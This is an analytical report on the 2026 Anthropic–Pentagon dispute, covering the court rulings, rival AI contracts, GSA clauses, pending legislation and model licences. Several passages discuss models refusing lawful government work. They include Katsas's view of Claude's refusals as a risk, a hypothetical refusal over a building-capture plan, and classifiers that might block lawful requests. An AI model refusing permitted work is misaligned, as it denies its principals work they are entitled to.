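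Officials wrote the formal justification afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth made his determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. Lin dates the same order to 5 March.

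### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let him keep a risky supplier out of defence systems. The older, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. Congress passed it because it feared that global supply chains left military computers open to attack. The newer is section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

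Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the 2018 Act concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product.

Disputes under the two laws also go to different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic did so on 9 March, and the same day it sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The San Francisco case went to Lin.

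The courts disagreed. On 26 March Lin suspended all the measures before her, though she said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude (Lin, 2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. The designation under the 2018 Act therefore stayed in force, and Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts.

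Many outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, including retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic (2026) told the court that nobody had filed one supporting the government.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

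Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the company's risk level rose when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The president and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. Lin rejected this partly because the Pentagon had worked under the two bans for two years without concern. That history is weaker evidence than she suggested, since the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to remove the bans until autumn 2025. The government's lawyers gave her position better support when they wrote in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the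 contract allowed. If that was the danger, signing the new terms would not have reduced it.

She also held that section 3252 did not fit Anthropic. She read it as aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. An analysis in Lawfare similarly argued that Congress wrote the section to deal with foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company over a contract.

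The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but neither he nor Michael explained which alternatives the department had considered. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company.

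Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that Lin's separate final order permanently blocked the measures but preserved that freedom. The government can therefore lawfully stop buying from a supplier that insists on a restriction, but in Lin's view it may not use its wider powers to punish the supplier for defending the restriction in public.

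### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems presented a risk covered by the law. Both judges had questioned at the hearing in May whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

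*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the facts the majority relied on. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to keep it from doing certain tasks, and these had more than once blocked work that government users requested. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

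Katsas treated the refusals as part of the evidence that a model could fail its users. Lin had considered similar incidents and drawn a different conclusion. She described one case of blocked work, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem, and she saw no sign of malice.

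On free speech, the majority decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would support the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits the word "not" after "did".

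| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the court apply to the designation? | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, nothing suggested that it would sabotage its models | Yes, the Pentagon had enough support for its finding |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
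| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The different definitions may explain why the courts disagreed about supply chain risk. A law about "any person" makes it easier to exclude a supplier with no hostile intent than a law about "an adversary" does. But the definitions cannot explain the disagreement over free speech, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts. Lin relied on what officials wrote about Anthropic's public statements, while the majority gave more weight to the refusal itself. Michael's memo supports both readings, because he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it went to the press.

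### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's. The Pentagon declined to comment.

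The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That record is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a win.

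What will happen to Lin's ruling is less clear. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal, but no such appeal has come to light. The government had appealed against her March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's order protects the use of Claude by civilian agencies, and by contractors for business unrelated to defence. Some contractors may stop using it anyway. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

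### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon argued on practical grounds that a supplier's limits could make an operation fail, and Katsas agreed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

The government changed its account of how Anthropic might interfere with Claude. On 17 March Michael declared that the company's leaders might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government did not dispute that Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The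 government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

Even without any interference, a model may refuse a request because of how it was trained. For example, a planner might ask Claude for the quickest way to capture a defended building, and Claude might decline because the plan involves killing. That would be a serious fault, and testing might not reveal every such case. An "all lawful uses" term would not fix it, however, because the fault would come from the training. The Pentagon would need a differently trained model, more testing or a second model in reserve.

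The contractual bans could also delay a ship's defence. If drones attacked faster than the crew could approve each shot, an officer might hesitate over whether an automatic defence counted as lethal autonomous warfare. Careful definitions would make such hesitation less likely but could not cover every emergency.

The government's lawyers also said that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Sharon Swingle told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's record is evidence against this, because it had loosened its military terms since 2024 and offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. But the Pentagon could not rule out that Anthropic's leaders would change their minds during a controversial war.

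Lin thought that the government had undermined its own case by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential. Needing Claude and distrusting its supplier are more compatible than she allowed, because a military that depends on a product is more vulnerable to the company that supplies it. Michael's "very close" email is harder to explain, as are the reports she cited that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

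The Pentagon argued on democratic grounds that elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, should decide how to use lawful force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on weapons, but the public has no such control over Amodei.

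This argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. They may have meant this as flexibility, but a general would have needed a company's permission in the middle of an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions.

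The argument is weaker against a fixed ban that the buyer has read before signing. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that a government that distrusts a model can stop doing business with its maker. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. A refusal to sell is close to a veto only if nobody else offers a comparable model or the buyer depends on this one too heavily to switch quickly. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon depended on Claude to some extent.

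### Anthropic's case for keeping the bans

Anthropic defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do such work dependably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. Language models sometimes misjudge situations, which is more dangerous when they act with little human supervision. A developer that trained and tested a model is well placed to know its weaknesses.

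However, the Pentagon also tests the models it uses, and an "any lawful use" term would not require it to put an unreliable model in charge of a weapon. Lin's order mentions Anthropic's testing but gives no results that outsiders could check. The reliability argument may also be temporary. If a later version of Claude made fewer mistakes than a human operator, Anthropic would have to drop the ban or defend it on other grounds.

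Such improvements would not remove Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance. The company regards domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a more capable model would make the surveillance more thorough. Amodei also argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A model could, for example, combine millions of lawfully held records into a profile of every person in a city. Anthropic's complaint was that the law allows too much, so limiting Claude to lawful uses would not resolve it.

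Anthropic refused to supply a tool for government surveillance, which left officials free to use other tools or ask Congress for clearer powers. Hegseth's supporters could argue that Congress should fill gaps in the law and that a company has no mandate to do so, but that objection would apply to a ban on government surveillance, which Anthropic was not seeking.

The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the bans would have restricted it little, apart from disputes over borderline cases. Anthropic could reply that a new secretary or a new war could change those intentions, while a contract term would still bind the department. That also gave the Pentagon a reason to refuse the bans, since it might later want to use Claude for those purposes.

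### What did the refusal cost?

Anthropic predicted to Lin that, if the measures took full effect, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters reported that by September the company was saying its designation had already cost it billions in lost business.

The losses Lin described in detail were much smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched from Claude to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members had also had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, because many had built Claude into products they sold to the government.

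The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June. Lin gave them little weight because she had by then suspended the measures being challenged in her court. Her reasoning is persuasive for the president's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. But the designation under the 2018 Act was in force throughout those months, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose Pentagon business as long as its other customers stayed.

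Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's existing contracts were cancelled. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

### Did the bans hold?

Anthropic never accepted the "all lawful uses" term on the Pentagon's conditions. No evidence has emerged that the military used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but this is only weak evidence that the military complied with the restrictions, because Anthropic could not see the prompts and much of the work was secret.

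The bans also became harder to police during the dispute. An Anthropic executive had asked a defence software company about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. Michael still listed the questioning in his memo as the final reason why Anthropic's "hostile posture" had worsened. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product has to ask questions to find out whether the customer is keeping to the contract. After the designation, other suppliers have reason to think that asking is risky.

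Both bans applied only to Claude, so even full compliance would not have limited the military's use of other companies' models. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

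## What limits remain in contracts that allow any lawful use?

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI have all agreed to supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and Google's reportedly depends on whether human oversight is "appropriate". OpenAI's ban on deliberately monitoring Americans goes further than the law. OpenAI also keeps some practical control because it runs the models itself.

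### The agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published extracts the next day. It listed three uses of its technology as red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

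Google amended an existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to put its Gemini models on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", according to an unnamed source cited by the technology news site The Information and relayed in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Reuters added that work on classified networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 Google employees had just published a letter urging the company to refuse such a deal.

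By then xAI also had a classified agreement, as the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) noted. Its terms are not public, but they probably include "any lawful use", because Hegseth had told officials in January to put that term in every AI contract.

| Company | Date | Public text | Permitted use | Limits the company reportedly kept |
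|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026, with an amendment announced on 2 March | Extracts | "all lawful purposes" | The three red lines |
| Google | 27 April 2026 | None; the details are classified | "any lawful government purpose" | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI | By April 2026 | None known | Classified work | None known |

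### Limits that repeat the law

OpenAI's contract prohibits less than its red lines do. The Pentagon may not use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause does not restrict the model's use in that weapon.

OpenAI's contract likewise bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions only where the same rules require a human's approval. A program that scored people's loyalty and barred the lowest scorers from military bases would arguably cross OpenAI's red line, but the contract would allow it unless some rule already required a person to approve each result.

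The contract also rules out domestic police work "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The 1878 Act generally stops the army from enforcing civilian law, but Congress has made exceptions. Under the Insurrection Act, for example, the president can send troops to suppress unrest. Those troops could then use OpenAI's model for policing without breaking this term.

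Repeating the law in a contract still has some value, because OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon used the model illegally, without waiting for a prosecutor or a court. But these terms add no new prohibition, and any limit based on a policy changes when an official rewrites that policy. The Decoder, a technology news site, similarly argued that "all lawful" use leaves plenty of leeway.

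### What Pentagon policy requires for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

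The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where and when a group of drones hunts for tanks, then leave each attack to the software. People also disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

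OpenAI's contract refers to policies that require human "control", but the directive requires human "judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control of an approved autonomous weapon, so the contract doesn't restrict the model's use in one. OpenAI could answer that judgment over the use of force is a form of control, and that the contract's sentence would otherwise have almost no effect. That reading is reasonable, but it gives "control" a meaning that the directive does not.

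The policy may also change soon. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. According to the administration's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum keeps AI systems controllable and preserves accountability under the chain of command. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public. A revision could make the rules stricter or looser, and OpenAI's weapons limit might change with them.

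### Did OpenAI freeze the 2023 rules?

OpenAI denies that its limits would move in this way, saying that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would still have to meet those standards if it later relaxed them. A contract can fix a standard at a given date. A building contract, for instance, can require a builder to follow the 2023 edition of a safety code even after a newer edition appears.

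*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) points to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". "Applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force when somebody uses the model, which counts against OpenAI's reading.

The published extracts give a date for Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing, so OpenAI has a good argument that the Pentagon must keep testing AI weapons to the 2023 standard. The sentence on human control has no date. The surveillance terms name laws such as the National Security Act of 1947, but the year is part of that law's title, and Congress has amended it many times since.

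Judging by the published text alone, the freeze probably covers little beyond testing. The unpublished parts of the contract may contain a clearer promise, and OpenAI's public explanation might help the company in court if the Pentagon accepted it during the negotiations.

### Data that anyone can buy

Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. Someone with enough of these records can often work out where a person sleeps, works and worships. US agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, have bought such data without a warrant, on the view that they do not need one for information sold on the open market. If that view is right, the Pentagon could lawfully have a model search the movements of millions of Americans for those who attended a protest, a use that a flat ban on mass domestic surveillance would forbid.

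OpenAI's original wording might not have prevented the Pentagon from using its models to monitor Americans. It forbade "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", in line with existing surveillance law. The Pentagon could have argued that records on sale to anyone were not private, or that monitoring under its own internal rules was not unconstrained.

The public reacted to the agreement with hostility. The rate at which people uninstalled ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 percent, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, and Claude was for a time the most downloaded app in the United States. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language for the agreement, under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring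 of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The better reading of the amendment is that OpenAI obtained a restriction on lawful surveillance. The amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon might read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, but the reference to bought data would then have almost no effect.

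But the ban covers only intentional surveillance. If an analyst had the model search purchased location records for foreign agents who visited a naval port, the model would have to sort through the movements of thousands of Americans who live nearby, and the Pentagon could call this incidental. A ban on analysing domestic location data in bulk would prevent the search. The term "U.S. persons" also leaves out many foreigners in the country, such as tourists and most foreign students, because in surveillance law it mainly means citizens and permanent residents.

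The Pentagon separately affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement; they would need a new one. This excludes some of the agencies most likely to want the model for surveillance, but OpenAI has not promised that a later agreement would contain the same ban.

### Google's condition of human oversight

Google's reported limit is looser. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the Pentagon shouldn't use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could use Gemini for mass surveillance as long as officials supervised it properly, and officials already supervise most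 surveillance programmes.

In *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*, a Google spokesperson says AI should not be used "for surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". Engadget's source said Google has no veto over how the government uses the technology. Google could therefore object that oversight was inadequate but apparently could not block the use.

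Google still decides what its own engineers build. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands, Tom's Hardware reported. The withdrawal does not prevent the Pentagon or another contractor from using Gemini for similar weapons work under the April agreement.

### Controls outside the wording

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI's published wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's outright ban, so the claim depends mainly on technical and practical controls.

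OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on military devices, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working after it loses radio contact, but less so for one with a reliable connection, because a model in a distant data centre could choose the targets and send them to the drone. OpenAI controls this limit for now, but it could later agree to install models on military hardware.

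OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that check how people use the model, and says these let it verify independently whether the Pentagon crosses a red line. Anthropic could not monitor the military's use of Claude Gov in this way. But a classifier can easily misjudge a user's purpose, because a request to match names with home addresses could come from a payroll office or from someone tracking protesters.

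OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the Pentagon use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The published terms do not specify whether these researchers can stop a use that worries them. OpenAI chooses and pays them, but the government grants and can withdraw their clearances. The researchers would have to keep secret any breach they discovered in classified work, so outsiders would depend on OpenAI to act.

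A model may also refuse a request because of its training. OpenAI promised not to supply models without safety training, and it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore influence what Gemini refuses to do, while OpenAI says the Pentagon has no such influence over ChatGPT's models.

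Suppliers have reasons not to use these controls aggressively. When the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation in September, it counted Claude's refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk. The June memorandum also orders the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The administration wants models from several suppliers, so it could replace one that refused too often. OpenAI could argue that its limits mostly follow the law, but that defence is weaker for its classifiers, which might block a lawful request by mistake.

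### Contracts for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a similar term for civilian agencies in March. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked the draft to the government's dispute with Anthropic.

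The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a supplier could have left in place the refusals that came from training. It would probably have had to switch off a filter that enforced company policy. An agency and a supplier could also negotiate different licence terms for a particular order.

After objections from industry, GSA dropped the broad licence in June. Under the revised draft, an agency could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in its contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA also removed the rule against refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

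Under the March draft, for example, a housing agency that bought a chatbot to answer tenants' questions could also have used it to search their messages for signs of immigration offences, provided the search was lawful, even if the supplier's policy prohibited it. Under the June draft, the agency would have needed a contract that covered such searches.

GSA issued a final clause in late September, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described many changes since June but no return of the broad licence. The government may suspend its use of a model at any time. Suppliers must report changes that significantly weaken a model's safety guardrails within seven days. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its usual regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

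GSA's final AI contract clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Use restrictions that don't conflict with the contract may still apply. For example, a supplier's ban on surveillance would not conflict with a contract for answering tenants' questions. But a supplier that signed a contract for surveillance would have trouble using its general policy to refuse the work.

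### Limits that Congress might enact

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act with a section on autonomous weapons and AI. Liang reports that the draft would put the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

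Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using these technologies to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. If so, it would protect foreign visitors whom OpenAI's amendment leaves out. But Liang found the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals, so its effect on purchased data could depend on how officials and courts read it.

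The committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office in a year when the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A statutory duty to test weapons protects people only if the office has the money and staff to carry it out.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, a provision the committee did not adopt. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The committee mostly followed a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats on defence.

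The House version tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but gives fewer specific rules. The full House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's own bill stalled that month when a motion to begin considering it won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). By mid-October, only the committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

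Congress has already legislated on the narrower issue of waivers of the autonomous weapons policy, in the previous year's defence act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The current policy, a 2023 directive, lets the deputy secretary waive the senior reviews when the military urgently needs a weapon.

### Should companies leave the limits to law?

A statute would apply to every supplier and to models the Pentagon builds itself, while contracts with different limits could confuse the people who have to follow them. For example, if a planning tool switches between Gemini and an OpenAI model without showing which one is answering, an officer could break one company's terms with a request that the other allows.

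OpenAI also made a version of the Pentagon's democratic argument against Anthropic, saying that AI companies need to work closely with the democratic process. On this view, a company that dislikes surveillance law should ask Congress to change it, as any citizen might.

Congress may take years to act, but the Pentagon is already using the models. In April, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI and warned that contracts could have loopholes until it did. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to add such limits to the defence act. If a company gives up its own ban while it waits for a statute, the gap may last for several generations of models.

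Much of the relevant "law" is policy the Pentagon writes for itself. It can revise Directive 3000.09 with little influence from voters and possibly without a vote in Congress. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that the June memorandum only pays lip service to keeping AI "consistent with" constitutional rights and privacy law.

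A supplier may also be unable to tell what the government considers lawful. Until 2013 the public did not know that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. A company that agreed in 2012 to support all lawful surveillance could have helped with the programme in good faith, because the government believed it was legal and kept its reasoning secret. A flat ban on mass domestic surveillance would have given the company grounds to refuse without first proving the programme illegal.

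## Who can change a restriction, and what would make it harder to reverse?

A developer can usually loosen a restriction on its own model without anyone's consent. Tightening one is harder, because people who already have copies can keep using them under the old terms. Outsiders get a say only if they own part of the model or have a contractual right to object, and most licences give them neither.

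### How the terms change

The developer of a hosted model can change its policy, and customers have to follow the new version. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) bound customers to its usage policies and to any other policies the company "may provide in writing". Anthropic (2024) similarly made its acceptable use policy part of its commercial terms and allowed for later updates. Customers therefore agree in advance to follow future rules.

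Customers sometimes get notice of a change. In a 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. Deleting a military ban does not reduce what the service can do, so this promise would not require OpenAI to announce a deletion like the one it made in January 2024.

Meta's Llama licences refer to a use policy at a web address, and Meta can edit that page at any time. It has already edited the online copy of the Llama 3.2 licence. The copy distributed with the weights links to the policy on an older Meta site, while the online copy links to Meta's developer site. Only the web addresses differ, so the edit was harmless, but the online copy has no note of the change and has the same release date as the distributed copy, 25 September 2024.

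It is unclear which version of the policy binds someone who downloaded Llama before an edit. When a contract refers to another document, courts usually apply the version that existed when the parties agreed, unless the contract provides for later versions. The Llama 3 policy gives the location of the "most recent copy" but does not include an agreement to accept future changes. A user could therefore resist a ban that Meta added later. If Meta deleted a ban, no user would object, and Meta would find it hard to sue someone for doing what its published policy allowed.

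A licence attached to released weights is the hardest to change for existing users, though the wording matters a great deal.

| | Meta's OPT-175B (2022) | Meta's Llama 3.2 (2024) | BigScience's BLOOM (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the licensor end the licence for a user who obeys it? | Yes, by giving notice | Only if the user sues Meta over intellectual property | No, the copyright licence is irrevocable |
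| How can the terms change for one user? | In a document signed by both sides | No procedure in the licence | No procedure in the licence |
| Can third parties enforce it? | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Can a distributor add its own terms? | Not if they alter or restrict Meta's | Not forbidden | Yes, for its modifications, if the use restrictions stay |

Under the OPT-175B licence, Meta could not change a user's terms without a signature. The licence also replaced all other agreements on the subject, written or oral. An encouraging email from a Meta employee would therefore not have let a military laboratory use the model. The Llama 3.2 licence dropped the signature rule, which makes informal exceptions easier.

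An owner that cannot change the terms of an old release can still waive them for chosen users or license the next release differently. McDuff and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion went from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source licence and back. Restoring restrictions works less well than removing them. The RAIL Initiative warns developers who switch from an open-source licence to an OpenRAIL that some users may stop using the model or build on an earlier version.

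### A Llama model and a defence contractor

Suppose a delivery company trains Llama 3.2 to plan lorry routes and publishes the trained model with a copy of Meta's licence. An American contractor wants to use it to plan ammunition convoys under a contract with the US Army.

The contractor needs permission from Meta for whatever comes from Llama, and from the delivery company for its modifications, which it owns under Meta's licence. This assumes that copyright covers the weights. If it does not, Meta and the delivery company can object only to use by people who have agreed to their terms.

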